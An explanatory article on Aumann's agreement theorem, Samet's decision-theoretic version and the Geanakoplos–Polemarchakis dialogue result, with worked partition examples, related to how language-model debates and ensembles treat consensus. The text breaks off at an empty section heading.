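# Aumann's agreement theorem, Samet's sure-thing formulation and consensus among AI models

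## What did Aumann prove, and where do AI systems look for agreement?

Robert Aumann published his agreement theorem, a result in probability theory, in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It concerns Bayesian agents, who assign a probability to every way the world might be and revise those probabilities by the ordinary rule for conditional probability when they learn something. Aumann proved that if two such agents start with identical probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the agents reached them from quite different information. Common knowledge means that both agents know the two probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on.

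Economists have used the theorem to study trade, and game theorists have used it to study what players can know about one another. More recently, it has appeared in work on artificial intelligence. Developers often put the same question to several language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text), let the models discuss it or simply count their answers, and treat agreement as a reason to trust the result. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the commitments of AI agents auditable, cites Aumann on such debates but cautions that applying the theorem to language models is "a modeling assumption, not a theorem". How large an assumption it is depends on exactly what Aumann proved.

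### States, information and posteriors

The state space is the set of all the ways the world might be, in as much detail as the question requires. For a single roll of a die, it is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. An event is any subset of the state space, so "the die shows at least 4" is the event {4, 5, 6}. Before learning anything, both agents hold the same probability distribution over the states, called their common prior and written p. If the die is fair, p assigns probability 1/6 to each number.

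Each agent then receives private information, described by an information partition. The partition divides the state space into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart the states in one cell. Suppose a referee looks at the die and tells agent 1 only which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the number. If the die shows 4, agent 1 learns only that the state lies in {3, 4}. In this framework, an agent knows an event when the event contains every state in the agent's current cell. Agent 1 therefore knows that the die shows less than 5, but does not know whether it shows at least 4.

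An agent's posterior for an event is the probability the agent gives it after conditioning the prior on that cell. Write Pᵢ(ω) for the cell of agent i that contains the state ω. The posterior for an event A is then

qᵢ(ω) = p(A ∩ Pᵢ(ω)) / p(Pᵢ(ω)),

which is the share of the cell's probability that falls inside A. With the die at 4, agent 1's posterior for "at least 4" is 1/2, because one of the two equally likely states in {3, 4} belongs to the event. With the die at 5 it would be 1.

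### Common knowledge

Something can be known to everyone without being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

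An endless list of conditions is hard to check, so a finite test is useful. Suppose agent 2 also has a partition, and the referee tells agent 2 which of the cells {1}, {2, 3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the number. If the die shows 4, agent 2 knows the number exactly and agent 1 knows that it is 3 or 4, so both know that it is not 1. But this is not common knowledge, because agent 1 cannot exclude a 3. If the die showed 3, agent 2 could not exclude a 2, and if it showed 2, agent 1 could not exclude a 1. So for all agent 1 knows, agent 2 thinks it possible that agent 1 thinks it possible that the die shows 1.

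A state at the end of such a chain is reachable from the true state. We can find all the reachable states by starting from the true one, adding every state that shares a cell with one already collected in either partition, and repeating until no new state appears. Starting from 4, this yields {1, 2, 3, 4}. Starting from 5, it yields only {5, 6}, because both agents have that cell. The sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} form a new partition, called the meet. The meet is the finest common coarsening of the two original partitions, meaning that each of its cells is both a union of agent 1's cells and a union of agent 2's cells, and no finer partition has that property.

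Aumann defined an event as common knowledge at a state when the event contains the cell of the meet in which the state lies. He also showed that this definition is equivalent to the endless list of "knows that" statements. Agent 1 knows an event if the event contains agent 1's cell, and knows that agent 2 knows it if the event contains every cell of agent 2 that overlaps that cell. Each further "knows that" adds the cells that overlap those already included, and together they make up the cell of the meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Morris Friedell with the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge and David Lewis with the first full philosophical one, both earlier, in the 1960s.

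### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if two agents have a common prior, and at the true state it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for an event A is q₁ and agent 2's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂. He published this "with some diffidence" because the proof is trivial once the framework is in place.

Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Since it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior is q₁, that posterior equals q₁ at every state in M and not only at the true one. M is also a disjoint union of agent 1's cells, say C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ. In each of them the definition of the posterior gives

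p(A ∩ Cⱼ) = q₁ · p(Cⱼ).

Adding these equations over all the cells gives

p(A ∩ M) = q₁ · p(M), and so q₁ = p(A ∩ M) / p(M).

The right-hand side is the prior probability of A given M, which does not depend on how agent 1 divides M into cells. Agent 2's cells also make up M, so the same steps show that q₂ = p(A ∩ M) / p(M). Informally, the probability of A given M is a weighted average of an agent's posteriors across the cells of M. The agents divide M differently, but this average is the same for both. Each agent's posterior is constant across the cells of M, so it equals the average, and the two posteriors are therefore equal.

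The proof uses each premise at a specific step. With different priors, the two sums would involve different functions p. Without Bayesian updating, the equation for a single cell would fail, and without common knowledge, the posterior need not be constant across M. The proof also tacitly assumes that the agents know each other's partitions. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes what each agent learns in it. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* explains that the assumption matters for any conversation because an agent who didn't know the other's partition could not draw conclusions from the other's messages.

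The common prior is the more contested premise. Aumann defended it with an argument from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that differences in subjective probability should come only from differences in information. Aumann conceded that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. He thought the evidence inconclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Dov Samet later based the version of the theorem for decisions instead on the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would make the same choice whichever way an unknown fact turns out should make it without knowing the fact.

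### Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough

Aumann used a small example to show that common knowledge cannot be weakened to plain knowledge. The example has four equally likely states. The event A is {1, 4}, and the true state is 1.

| State | In A? | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's posterior | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | yes | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
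| 2 | no | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4} | 1 |

At the true state the posteriors are 1/2 and 1/3, and each agent knows the other's. Agent 1 considers states 1 and 2 possible, and agent 2's posterior is 1/3 in both. Agent 2 considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible, and agent 1's posterior is 1/2 in all three.

The chain of knowledge fails one level up, because agent 2 does not know that agent 1 knows the figure of 1/3. Agent 2 cannot exclude state 3, where agent 1's cell would be {3, 4}. Agent 1 would then be unable to exclude state 4, where agent 2 is certain of A. So as far as agent 2 can tell, agent 1 may be unsure whether agent 2's posterior is 1/3 or 1. State 3 links the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the only cell of the meet is the whole state space. Agent 2's posterior is not constant there, so the proof does not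 apply.

Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) contains a similar case, in which two people know that they disagree but their disagreement is not common knowledge. Aumann's example is odder because the disagreement is common knowledge. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 in every state and agent 2's is never 1/2, but agent 2's exact posterior is not common knowledge. The theorem rules out only common knowledge of two specific, unequal posteriors, so the popular paraphrase, that two such agents can never have common knowledge of a disagreement, is a little too strong.

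They also cannot have common knowledge that agent 1's posterior is higher. Each agent's posteriors, averaged over M, must equal the prior probability of A given M, so one agent's posterior cannot be higher than the other's in every state of M. In the example, agent 2's posterior is below agent 1's in three states and far above it in the fourth, and its average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as agent 1's.

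### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shared probability is accurate. Two agents who have learned nothing about how a fair die landed will both assign probability 5/6 to it not showing a 6, and this can be common knowledge between them even when the die shows a 6. Aaronson sets accuracy aside when he studies how fast agents can agree. He points out that two agents who ignored their evidence and both answered 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. On this view, agreement is interesting only if the agents have made a good-faith effort to reason as Bayesians would.

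The theorem also does not imply that the agents agree before they talk. In the four-state example, the two agents start with posteriors of 1/2 and 1/3 without violating any rule of probability. A further result, about conversations, is that announcing posteriors changes what each agent knows and can bring the two figures together.

The agents need not hold the same evidence either. If the four states and the event A stay the same but agent 2's cells become {1, 3} and {2, 4}, both agents have posterior 1/2 in every state. The posteriors are therefore common knowledge and, as the theorem requires, equal. But at state 1, agent 1 has excluded states 3 and 4, while agent 2 has excluded states 2 and 4. As Aaronson notes, neither agent needs to have any idea what sort of evidence the other's estimate is based on.

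Finally, the theorem's condition may be impossible to meet. In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet asked when agents with a common prior can have common knowledge that their posteriors for an event coincide. This is possible exactly when there is a nonempty finite event F at which it is common knowledge that the agents cannot tell whether the original event occurred, and this remains so once F itself becomes common knowledge. Aumann's example fails this test because, in state 4, agent 2 would be certain of A while agent 1, unable to exclude state 3, would not. This is true for any common prior that gives every state positive probability.

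### Three ways of using several models

Builders of AI systems look for agreement through three practices. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates debate meant to produce an answer from debate meant to help a judge assess answers. Here, the first is called collaborative debate and the second judged debate. The third practice is using ensembles, in which the models do not talk to each other.

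In collaborative debate, models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise, with no assigned sides. The practice goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model answer independently, then each receives the others' answers and a prompt to update its own. This repeats for a number of rounds, with the aim of reaching a single common answer. This practice is the closest of the three to the situation of Aumann's agents, since every participant states a view and sees everyone else's.

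Some versions use agreement as the stopping rule. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a procedure in which an odd number of agents answer, and if more than half give the same answer, the system outputs it without any debate. Otherwise, the agents see the candidate answers and reasoning from the previous round and try again, until a majority forms. If there is still no majority after the last permitted round, the system picks one of the final answers at random.

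Researchers who use the method generally distinguish consensus from correctness. *MADIAVE* (2025), which applies debate to inferring unstated product attributes, expects the agents to converge gradually but warns that their consensus may be wrong. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores the two separately for teams of three different models. It reports the share of initially disputed questions that end in unanimity, how often such a consensus is correct, and the accuracy of the final majority vote over all questions.

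It is also unclear what should count as agreement. Qian had small committees of models debate 50 opinion questions and recorded how strongly each model said it agreed with its peer and which answer it chose. Depending on the committee's make-up, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement when the models were told to be friendly, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% when they were told to be hostile. But in every configuration, the final answer matched the initial one in over 90% of comparisons. A developer who judged success by how much the models said they agreed would mostly be measuring the tone of the prompt.

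In judged debate, models argue opposing answers, and success depends on a judge's decision rather than on the models agreeing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the hope that a judge who could not have found the right answer can still recognise a good refutation of a wrong one.

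Experimenters now commonly assign each debater a side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each. They required each copy to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position, which is the goal of collaborative debate but would have spoiled this experiment. They measured success by the judge's accuracy, which for human judges rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a weaker model as the judge and tests whether debate helps it give a stronger model's answers more accurate reward labels, the scores used in training.

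An ensemble is a set of models or samples whose answers are combined without discussion. In self-consistency, a developer samples one model many times on the same question and keeps the most common answer. Other ensembles poll a panel of different models. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. A majority counts as success, and users readily take a larger majority as a sign of greater certainty. Some products require more than a majority. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* describes a consumer application that sends each query to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, flags disagreements, and accepts only information backed by consensus.

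Requiring all advisers to agree excludes many questions even in ideal conditions. If three independent advisers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but all three agree on only 52% of the questions. Fujie (2026) analyses the general case in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. As the panel grows, a split becomes nearly inevitable, and when the advisers' accuracy is below 80%, a large enough panel is more likely to be split than to have a correct majority. A split alone is therefore not evidence that the vote has failed.

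The members of an ensemble never see one another's answers, so no member's answer becomes common knowledge among them. Only the person or program that counts the votes can see whether they agree.

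## How does Samet derive agreement from the sure-thing principle?

Aumann's theorem is about probabilities, but models that debate or vote mostly state answers, and other agents have to choose actions. In *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, Samet (2022) proves a counterpart for decisions of any kind. He traces it to the sure-thing principle, a principle for a single decision maker that the statistician Leonard Savage introduced with a story in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

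### Savage's businessman

A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Democratic candidate was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was going to win. Following the sure-thing principle, he decides to buy even though he does not know who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle governing decisions is so readily accepted.

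The principle assumes that the choice doesn't affect the unknown fact. A student might skip revision if they learned that they would pass, and also if they learned that they would fail. It doesn't follow that the student should skip revision now, because revising changes the chance of passing.

Savage told the story in terms of what the businessman knows, but he did not formalise the principle that way. He explained that this would introduce undefined terms about knowledge and possibility, which would be mathematically useless without further postulates to govern them. He kept the principle as informal motivation and adopted a postulate, P2, that mentions only preferences. If two options have the same consequences whenever a given event does not occur, P2 requires that the preference between them not depend on what those shared consequences are. *The sure-thing principle and P2* (2017) shows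 that this postulate is strictly stronger than the principle Savage originally had in mind.

The missing theory of knowledge came later. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published a formal model in 1962, and Aumann's 1976 paper gave one for several agents, using the partitions and cells described above. Samet uses Aumann's model to state the principle as Savage told it.

### Following a better-informed agent

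Samet first splits the businessman into two agents, one before the election and one after it. The later agent will know who won and will buy in either case. The earlier agent knows this, so he should buy too. The argument doesn't require the two agents to be the same person, so Samet replaces the earlier one with Adam and the later one with Eve. Under his principle of following the knowledgeable, Adam must make the same decision as Eve if he knows what she has decided and knows that she knows everything he knows. A language model that defers to a better-informed one acts on this principle.

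A second version of the principle is stated in terms of what the agents know. Samet calls everything an agent knows at a given state the agent's ken, a term he had used in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* (1990). After the election, the businessman will have one of two kens, one including the fact that the Democrat won and the other the fact that the Republican won. Both include the fact that one of the two won, which is all he knows about the result today. Since he would buy with either ken, the facts that distinguish them are irrelevant to the decision, and what they have in common should be enough to decide on.

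Samet calls this independence of irrelevant knowledge. If Adam's ken is the intersection of some of Eve's kens, and Eve makes the same decision in all of those kens, then Adam must make it too. Samet compares this to a form of argument in the Mishnah, the ancient code of Jewish law. If two sets of circumstances lead to the same ruling, the circumstances they share are what matter, so the ruling extends to any case that includes them. Samet's principle is narrower because it covers only an agent whose ken is exactly the intersection.

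To write these conditions as formulas, let Ω be the whole state space and Pᵢ(ω), as before, the cell of agent i at state ω. The agent's ken at ω is the collection of all events that contain this cell:

kenᵢ(ω) = {E : Pᵢ(ω) ⊆ E}.

In the die example, agent 1's ken when the die shows 4 consists of every event that contains both 3 and 4. The ken for the cell {1, 2} consists of every event that contains both 1 and 2. The events in both kens are those that contain all of {1, 2, 3, 4}. So the intersection of two kens corresponds to the union of their cells, and a larger cell means a smaller ken. Samet's proofs use this correspondence between kens and cells throughout.

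A decision function dᵢ assigns a decision to each of agent i's kens, and [dᵢ = d] is the set of states at which agent i's decision is d. KᵢE is the set of states at which agent i knows E, and ¬KᵢE is the set of all other states. Following the knowledgeable requires, for any two agents i and j and any decision d, that

⋂ (¬KᵢE ∪ KᵢKⱼE) ∩ Kᵢ[dⱼ = d] ⊆ [dᵢ = d],

where the large intersection runs over all events E. The expression in round brackets covers the states at which i either does not know E or knows that j knows it. Taking the intersection over every E leaves the states at which i knows that j knows at least as much. The next term adds that i knows j's decision to be d. At every state that meets both conditions, i's own decision must be d.

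For independence of irrelevant knowledge, let k be one of agent i's kens and 𝒦 a nonempty family of agent j's kens. The condition is

if k = ⋂𝒦 and dⱼ(k′) = d for every k′ in 𝒦, then dᵢ(k) = d.

Samet's first theorem is that a pair of decision functions satisfies one of the two conditions exactly when it satisfies the other. Agent i knows that j knows at least as much as i does exactly when i's cell is a union of j's cells, which means that i's ken is an intersection of j's kens. Agent i knows that j's decision is d exactly when j decides d in each of those cells.

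### When neither agent knows more than the other

Agents who follow the decisions of more knowledgeable agents can still have common knowledge that their own decisions differ. In an example with four states, agent 1 has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and agent 2 has the cells {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Agent 1 chooses a in every state, and agent 2 chooses b in every state.

At state 1, only agent 1 knows the event {1, 2}, and only agent 2 knows the event {1, 3}. The other three states are similar, so neither agent ever knows at least as much as the other. The principle therefore never applies, and the agents satisfy it vacuously. But because neither agent's decision varies, it is common knowledge in every state that agent 1 chooses a and agent 2 chooses b, so they agree to disagree.

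We can now add a third agent who cannot tell any of the four states apart. This agent knows that agent 1 knows at least as much and chooses a, so the principle requires the third agent to choose a. The third agent also knows that agent 2 knows at least as much and chooses b, so the principle requires it to choose b as well, and no decision meets both requirements.

Samet had based an earlier agreement theorem on this contradiction, published online in 2008 and in print as *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case* (2010). He called the principle of following the knowledgeable the interpersonal sure-thing principle. He defined an epistemic dummy as an agent such that every other agent knows at least as much at every state. He required that, whenever an epistemic dummy joins the group, the newcomer can be given a decision function that preserves the principle. The two agents above fail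 this requirement. Samet proved that agents who meet it cannot have common knowledge of different decisions.

In the proof, the dummy's partition is the meet of the other agents' partitions, so the dummy knows exactly what is common knowledge among them. If their decisions are common knowledge, the dummy knows them all. It also knows that each of the other agents knows at least as much as it does. The dummy must therefore make the same decision as each of them, so they must all have made the same decision.

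Samet supports the requirement about the newcomer with a story about detectives, which Aumann had told and attributed to the economist Michael Bacharach. Alice and Bob graduated from the same police academy and are investigating a murder. They learn that a third graduate, E. P. Dummy, is also on the case, but everyone knows that Dummy gets all his information from television. Learning this gives Alice and Bob no reason to change their conclusions. Dummy, trained in the same methods, should also be able to reach a decision that fits with theirs. The story makes the requirement plausible for agents who share a method, but it isn't a derivation from a weaker assumption.

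### The extended principle and the second theorem

In 2022, Samet replaced the imaginary newcomer with a condition on the agents who are actually there. Take a family of Adam's kens in which Adam always makes the same decision, and a family of Eve's kens in which Eve always makes the same decision. If the two families have the same intersection, then Adam's decision and Eve's decision must be the same. With 𝒦₁ and 𝒦₂ for the two families, this extended independence of irrelevant knowledge is the condition

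if ⋂𝒦₁ = ⋂𝒦₂, d₁(k) = a for every k in 𝒦₁, and d₂(k) = b for every k in 𝒦₂, then a = b.

When one family contains only one ken, the extended condition reduces to the original one. It also covers cases in which neither agent's ken is the intersection. In the four-state example, the intersection of each agent's two kens contains only the event Ω, because no smaller event includes all four states. The extended condition therefore requires a = b, and the two agents violate it even though each always knows some event besides Ω.

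The last of Samet's four conditions is the impossibility of agreeing to disagree. In words, if Adam's and Eve's decisions are common knowledge between them, these decisions are the same. Writing CE for the set of states at which an event E is common knowledge, the condition is

if C([d₁ = a] ∩ [d₂ = b]) is not empty, then a = b.

Samet's second theorem is that the extended condition and the impossibility of agreeing to disagree are equivalent.

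To prove one direction, suppose that agreeing to disagree is impossible, and take two families of kens that meet the requirements of the extended condition. Since their intersections are the same, the unions of the corresponding cells are the same set, F. This set is a union of agent 1's cells and also of agent 2's, so it is a union of cells of the meet. Agent 1 decides a and agent 2 decides b throughout F, so these decisions are common knowledge at every state in F. By assumption, a = b.

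For the other direction, suppose that the extended condition holds and that, at some state, it is common knowledge that agent 1 decides a and agent 2 decides b. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains this state. The kens that each agent has at states in M form a family. Each agent's cells within M together make up M, so the intersection of either family consists of all events that contain M. Agent 1 decides a at every ken in its family and agent 2 decides b at every ken in its own, so the extended condition gives a = b. With more than two agents, Samet applies the result to each pair.

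Aumann's theorem fits this pattern when the decision is to report one's posterior for a fixed event A. If either agent reports the same posterior in every cell that makes up F, Aumann's averaging argument shows that this posterior is the prior probability of A given F. So two agents with a common prior who report posteriors always satisfy the extended condition, but for other decisions we have to check or assume it.

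### What the agents have to share

The second theorem contains no probabilities and no prior. It shows only that two conditions are equivalent, so it does not establish that any given pair of agents, human or artificial, satisfies either one. Two agents who make different decisions under common knowledge do not refute the theorem, because they also violate the extended condition. Samet adds a reason why agreeing to disagree might count as a fault in reasoning, but that reason is only as good as the case for the extended condition.

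Samet explicitly assumes that the agents share the same interests. For the businessman, this means his preferences do not change between today and tomorrow. For Adam and Eve, Samet suggests imagining two doctors who must decide about a patient and who both care only about the patient's interests. Without shared interests, Adam cannot infer from Eve's decision what his own should be. Debaters arguing opposite sides before a judge do not share interests in this way.

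Shared interests are not enough, however. Suppose the two doctors have read the same notes and hold no private information, but one thinks drug X is more likely to work and the other thinks drug Y is. They want the same outcome and know each other's recommendations, but they still disagree. They violate Samet's principle of following the knowledgeable, because each knows that the other knows at least as much. Samet's 2010 paper proves that agents who obey the principle and are equally knowledgeable always make the same decision. The principle therefore already excludes disagreements that come from different priors. Although the theorem's statement doesn't mention a common prior, the theorem still doesn't apply to agents who would draw different conclusions from the same information.

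The step from the original condition to the extended one also needs its own argument. Savage's story supports the original condition because Adam and Eve can be one person at two times. Samet points out that the extended condition can't be read this way, since neither agent has to know more than the other. He relies on the further assumption that if an agent makes the same decision in every ken of a family, then what matters for the decision is what those kens have in common, even if nobody's knowledge is limited to that. The example of two agents with four states shows that a reader could accept the businessman's reasoning and still reject this assumption without contradiction.

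In Aumann's partition model, knowledge has three properties: whatever an agent knows is true (truth), an agent who knows something knows that they know it (positive introspection), and an agent who does not know something knows that they don't (negative introspection). Samet's equivalences hold with only the first two.

An agent who lacks the third might know that an alarm is sounding whenever it sounds, but draw no conclusion from silence. When the alarm is silent, the agent considers both states possible. The agent then does not know that the alarm is sounding, and does not know that they lack this knowledge, because they cannot rule out the state in which they would have it. The set of states the agent considers possible is {sounding} when the alarm sounds and {sounding, silent} when it is silent. These sets overlap without being identical, so they do not form a partition.

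For such agents, Samet replaces the meet with evident events, which every agent knows whenever they occur. The proof still works when the smallest evident event containing the true state replaces M. In 1990, Samet had already extended Aumann's probabilistic theorem to agents whose knowledge satisfies only truth and positive introspection. He also showed that the truth assumption can be dropped if the common prior gives probability zero to states in which an agent takes something false to be knowledge.

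### The earlier route and its flaw

Before Samet, Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Bacharach in 1985 independently extended Aumann's theorem to decisions by a shorter argument than his. Both used a function δ that assigns to every event E the decision δ(E) to make when E is all one knows. Agents are like-minded if they follow the same δ. In Bacharach's version of the sure-thing principle, if E and F have no states in common and δ(E) and δ(F) are both d, then δ(E ∪ F) is also d.

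Bonanno and Nehring's *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (1997) illustrates the sure-thing principle with a bloodstain. If Alice would arrest the butler whether the blood was type A, B, AB or O, she should arrest him without sending the stain to the laboratory.

Suppose it is common knowledge that agent 1 decides a and agent 2 decides b, and let M again be the relevant cell of the meet. M is a union of agent 1's cells, and δ assigns a to each of them, so δ(M) = a. The same argument for agent 2 gives δ(M) = b, so a = b.

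In 1990, Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that δ(M) usually stands for a decision in a situation that no agent could be in. The principle is supposed to compare an agent who knows more with the same agent knowing less, but in a partition model an agent never simply knows less in one state than in another. Samet's 2010 paper explains why. If an agent knows a fact in one state but not in a second, then in the second state they know, by negative introspection, that they don't know the fact. They did not know this in the first state. Each ken therefore contains something that the other lacks, so their intersection is not a ken of that agent. Like-mindedness raises a similar problem, since it depends on what agent 1 would decide at agent 2's cells, which are generally not cells of agent 1.

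Moses and Nachum added a counterexample, which Bonanno and Nehring retell. Two detectives, Columbo and Maigret, follow the same rule in investigating a murder with three suspects, A, B and C. A detective who knows the culprit indicts that person. One who has excluded exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and one who has excluded nobody makes no arrest. Maigret has found no clues. Columbo has excluded either B or C, and A comes first in both cases. So it is common knowledge that Columbo will arrest A and that Maigret will make no arrest.

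This outcome violates Bacharach's condition. The rule assigns the arrest of A to both of Columbo's cells, which have no states in common, but assigns no arrest to their union, which is Maigret's only cell. Moses and Nachum argue that the condition makes no sense here, because Columbo could not have Maigret's information. Maigret knows that Columbo has excluded either B or C, although Maigret himself has excluded neither. If Columbo had excluded neither, he would know that, so he could not also know that he had excluded one of them.

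Samet's approach avoids the difficulty by comparing two agents in the same state, rather than considering what Columbo would do with less information. Suppose that Maigret knows Columbo is at least as knowledgeable as he is and is about to arrest A. If the two share an interest in solving the case, following the knowledgeable requires Maigret to arrest A as well. The detectives' rule still breaks this principle, but the principle now applies to a situation that Maigret is actually in.

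Bassel Tarbush, an economist at Oxford, instead kept the single-agent comparison and added the missing situations, in which the agent knows less, to the model. His *Agreeing on decisions* (2013) treats the sure-thing principle as a counterfactual claim about what an agent would do with less information. *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* (2016) develops this with the example of a woman who takes an umbrella both when she knows it is very sunny and when she knows it is raining heavily. In the original model, she always knows which is the case. Tarbush adds counterfactual states in which she considers both possible, so that the union of her two cells describes information she could have. The principle then requires her to take the umbrella in those states as well.

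Nobody in the model, including the woman herself, considers a counterfactual state possible. The other agents' information doesn't change, so her extra ignorance is secret. The drawback is that in these states she can have false beliefs and can fail to know that she doesn't know something. In 2013 Tarbush interpreted such a state as one where the agent imagines knowing less, but in the 2016 paper the agent really does know less there. Tarbush argues that a decision to take an umbrella when one doesn't know the weather is more convincing than a decision to take one when one merely imagines not knowing it.

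Tarbush defines each agent's decisions only for that agent's own cells and unions of them. Like-mindedness then requires two agents to make the same decision only at events available to both. The set M is available to both, so Bacharach's argument works again. Tarbush acknowledges that the proof does not need the counterfactual states, which give meaning to the decisions at M. His version needs no epistemic dummy and, unlike Samet's interpersonal principle, applies directly to a single agent, as Savage's did. It must still assume that the agents are like-minded.

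### Which ways of deciding obey the principle?

Even a common prior and a common rule do not guarantee agreement on every kind of report. Suppose there are two equally likely states. One agent learns which state holds and the other learns nothing. Each reports "confident" if they give either state a probability of at least 90%, and "not confident" otherwise. The informed agent always reports "confident", and the uninformed agent always reports "not confident". Because the reports never vary, both are common knowledge, even though they differ.

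This does not contradict Aumann, because the informed agent's posterior for s is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so it is not common knowledge. It does not contradict Samet either, because the reporting rule violates the sure-thing principle. The uninformed agent would report "confident" if it learned that s holds, and also if it learned that t holds. The principle would therefore require it to report "confident" even when it doesn't know which holds, which would be absurd. The principle suits choices that are good or bad depending on the state of the world, but a report of confidence describes how much the agent knows, which changes when the agent learns the state.

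A rule that names the most probable answer, by contrast, satisfies the sure-thing principle if the agents settle ties by the same fixed order, such as alphabetical order. Suppose an agent would name x in each of several cells that have no states in common. In each cell, x is at least as probable as any other answer y. The probabilities of x and y given the union of the cells are weighted averages of their probabilities in the cells, with the same weights for both. So x is at least as probable as y given the union, and the fixed order ensures that x also wins any ties there. Two agents who share a prior and this rule therefore cannot have common knowledge that their answers differ. Without a fixed order, two agents who know nothing about s and t could settle a tie between them differently, one naming s and the other t, and this could be common knowledge.

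Bonanno and Nehring give a general test. They call a rule that maps probability distributions to reports proper if, whenever two distributions lead to the same report, every mixture of them does too. Rules that report the probability of an event, the expected value of a quantity or the set of actions with the highest expected utility all pass. The confidence report fails because certainty of s and certainty of t both lead to "confident", but an equal mixture of them does not. It would pass if the agents also had to name the state they were confident of, because the two certainties would then lead to different reports.

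Any two agents with a common prior who use the same proper rule satisfy Samet's extended condition, by the averaging argument above. Bonanno and Nehring prove a kind of converse for two agents: if there is no proper rule under which they can agree to disagree, their beliefs are consistent with a common prior, though possibly one that gives the actual state probability zero. So Samet's theorem avoids priors when it concerns a single kind of decision, but requiring two agents to agree on everything a proper rule can report implies a common prior in this weak sense.

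## How does talking lead to agreement, and is the agreed answer the best one?

Aumann's theorem and Samet's both assume that posteriors or decisions are already common knowledge, without explaining how they become so. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) described a conversation that produces this common knowledge. Two agents with a common prior and finite information partitions take turns announcing their posteriors for an event, and each revises after hearing the other. After finitely many announcements, they reach the same posterior.

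### Announcing posteriors in turn

Since each agent knows the other's partition, the listener can discard every state in which the speaker would have said something else.

Aumann's example with four equally likely states shows how talking leads to agreement. As before, A is {1, 4} and the true state is 1. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and agent 2's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

| Announcement | What it rules out | States still publicly possible |
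|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: 1/2 | nothing, since agent 1 would say 1/2 in any state | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Agent 2: 1/3 | state 4, where agent 2 would say 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Agent 1: 1/2 | state 3, where agent 1 would now say 0 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 2: 1/2 | nothing | 1, 2 |

Agent 1 says 1/2 twice, but agent 2 learns something only from the second announcement. Once state 4 has been ruled out, agent 1 would know that the state was 3 if its cell were {3, 4}, and would say 0. Agent 1 says 1/2 instead, so agent 2 rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2. If the agents speak simultaneously in each round, they announce 1/2 and 1/3 in the first two rounds, and both say 1/2 in the third.

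The conversation must end because there are only finitely many states to rule out. Suppose both agents have spoken and the next announcement rules out nothing. The speaker would then have said the same thing in every remaining state. The other agent's posterior is also the same in all those states, because that agent's last announcement ruled out every state where it would have been different. Both posteriors are therefore common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

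For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which the agents repeat the same two conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. A larger version of the four-state example, with nine equally likely states and A = {1, 5, 9}, behaves this way. Agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and agent 2's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. In state 1, the agents take turns announcing their posteriors, starting with agent 1, and the sequence is 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/3. With sixteen states arranged in the same pattern, agent 2 says 1/5 three times before moving to 1/4, and each further enlargement adds one more repetition. Every announcement after the first rules out more states until the agents agree.

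### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

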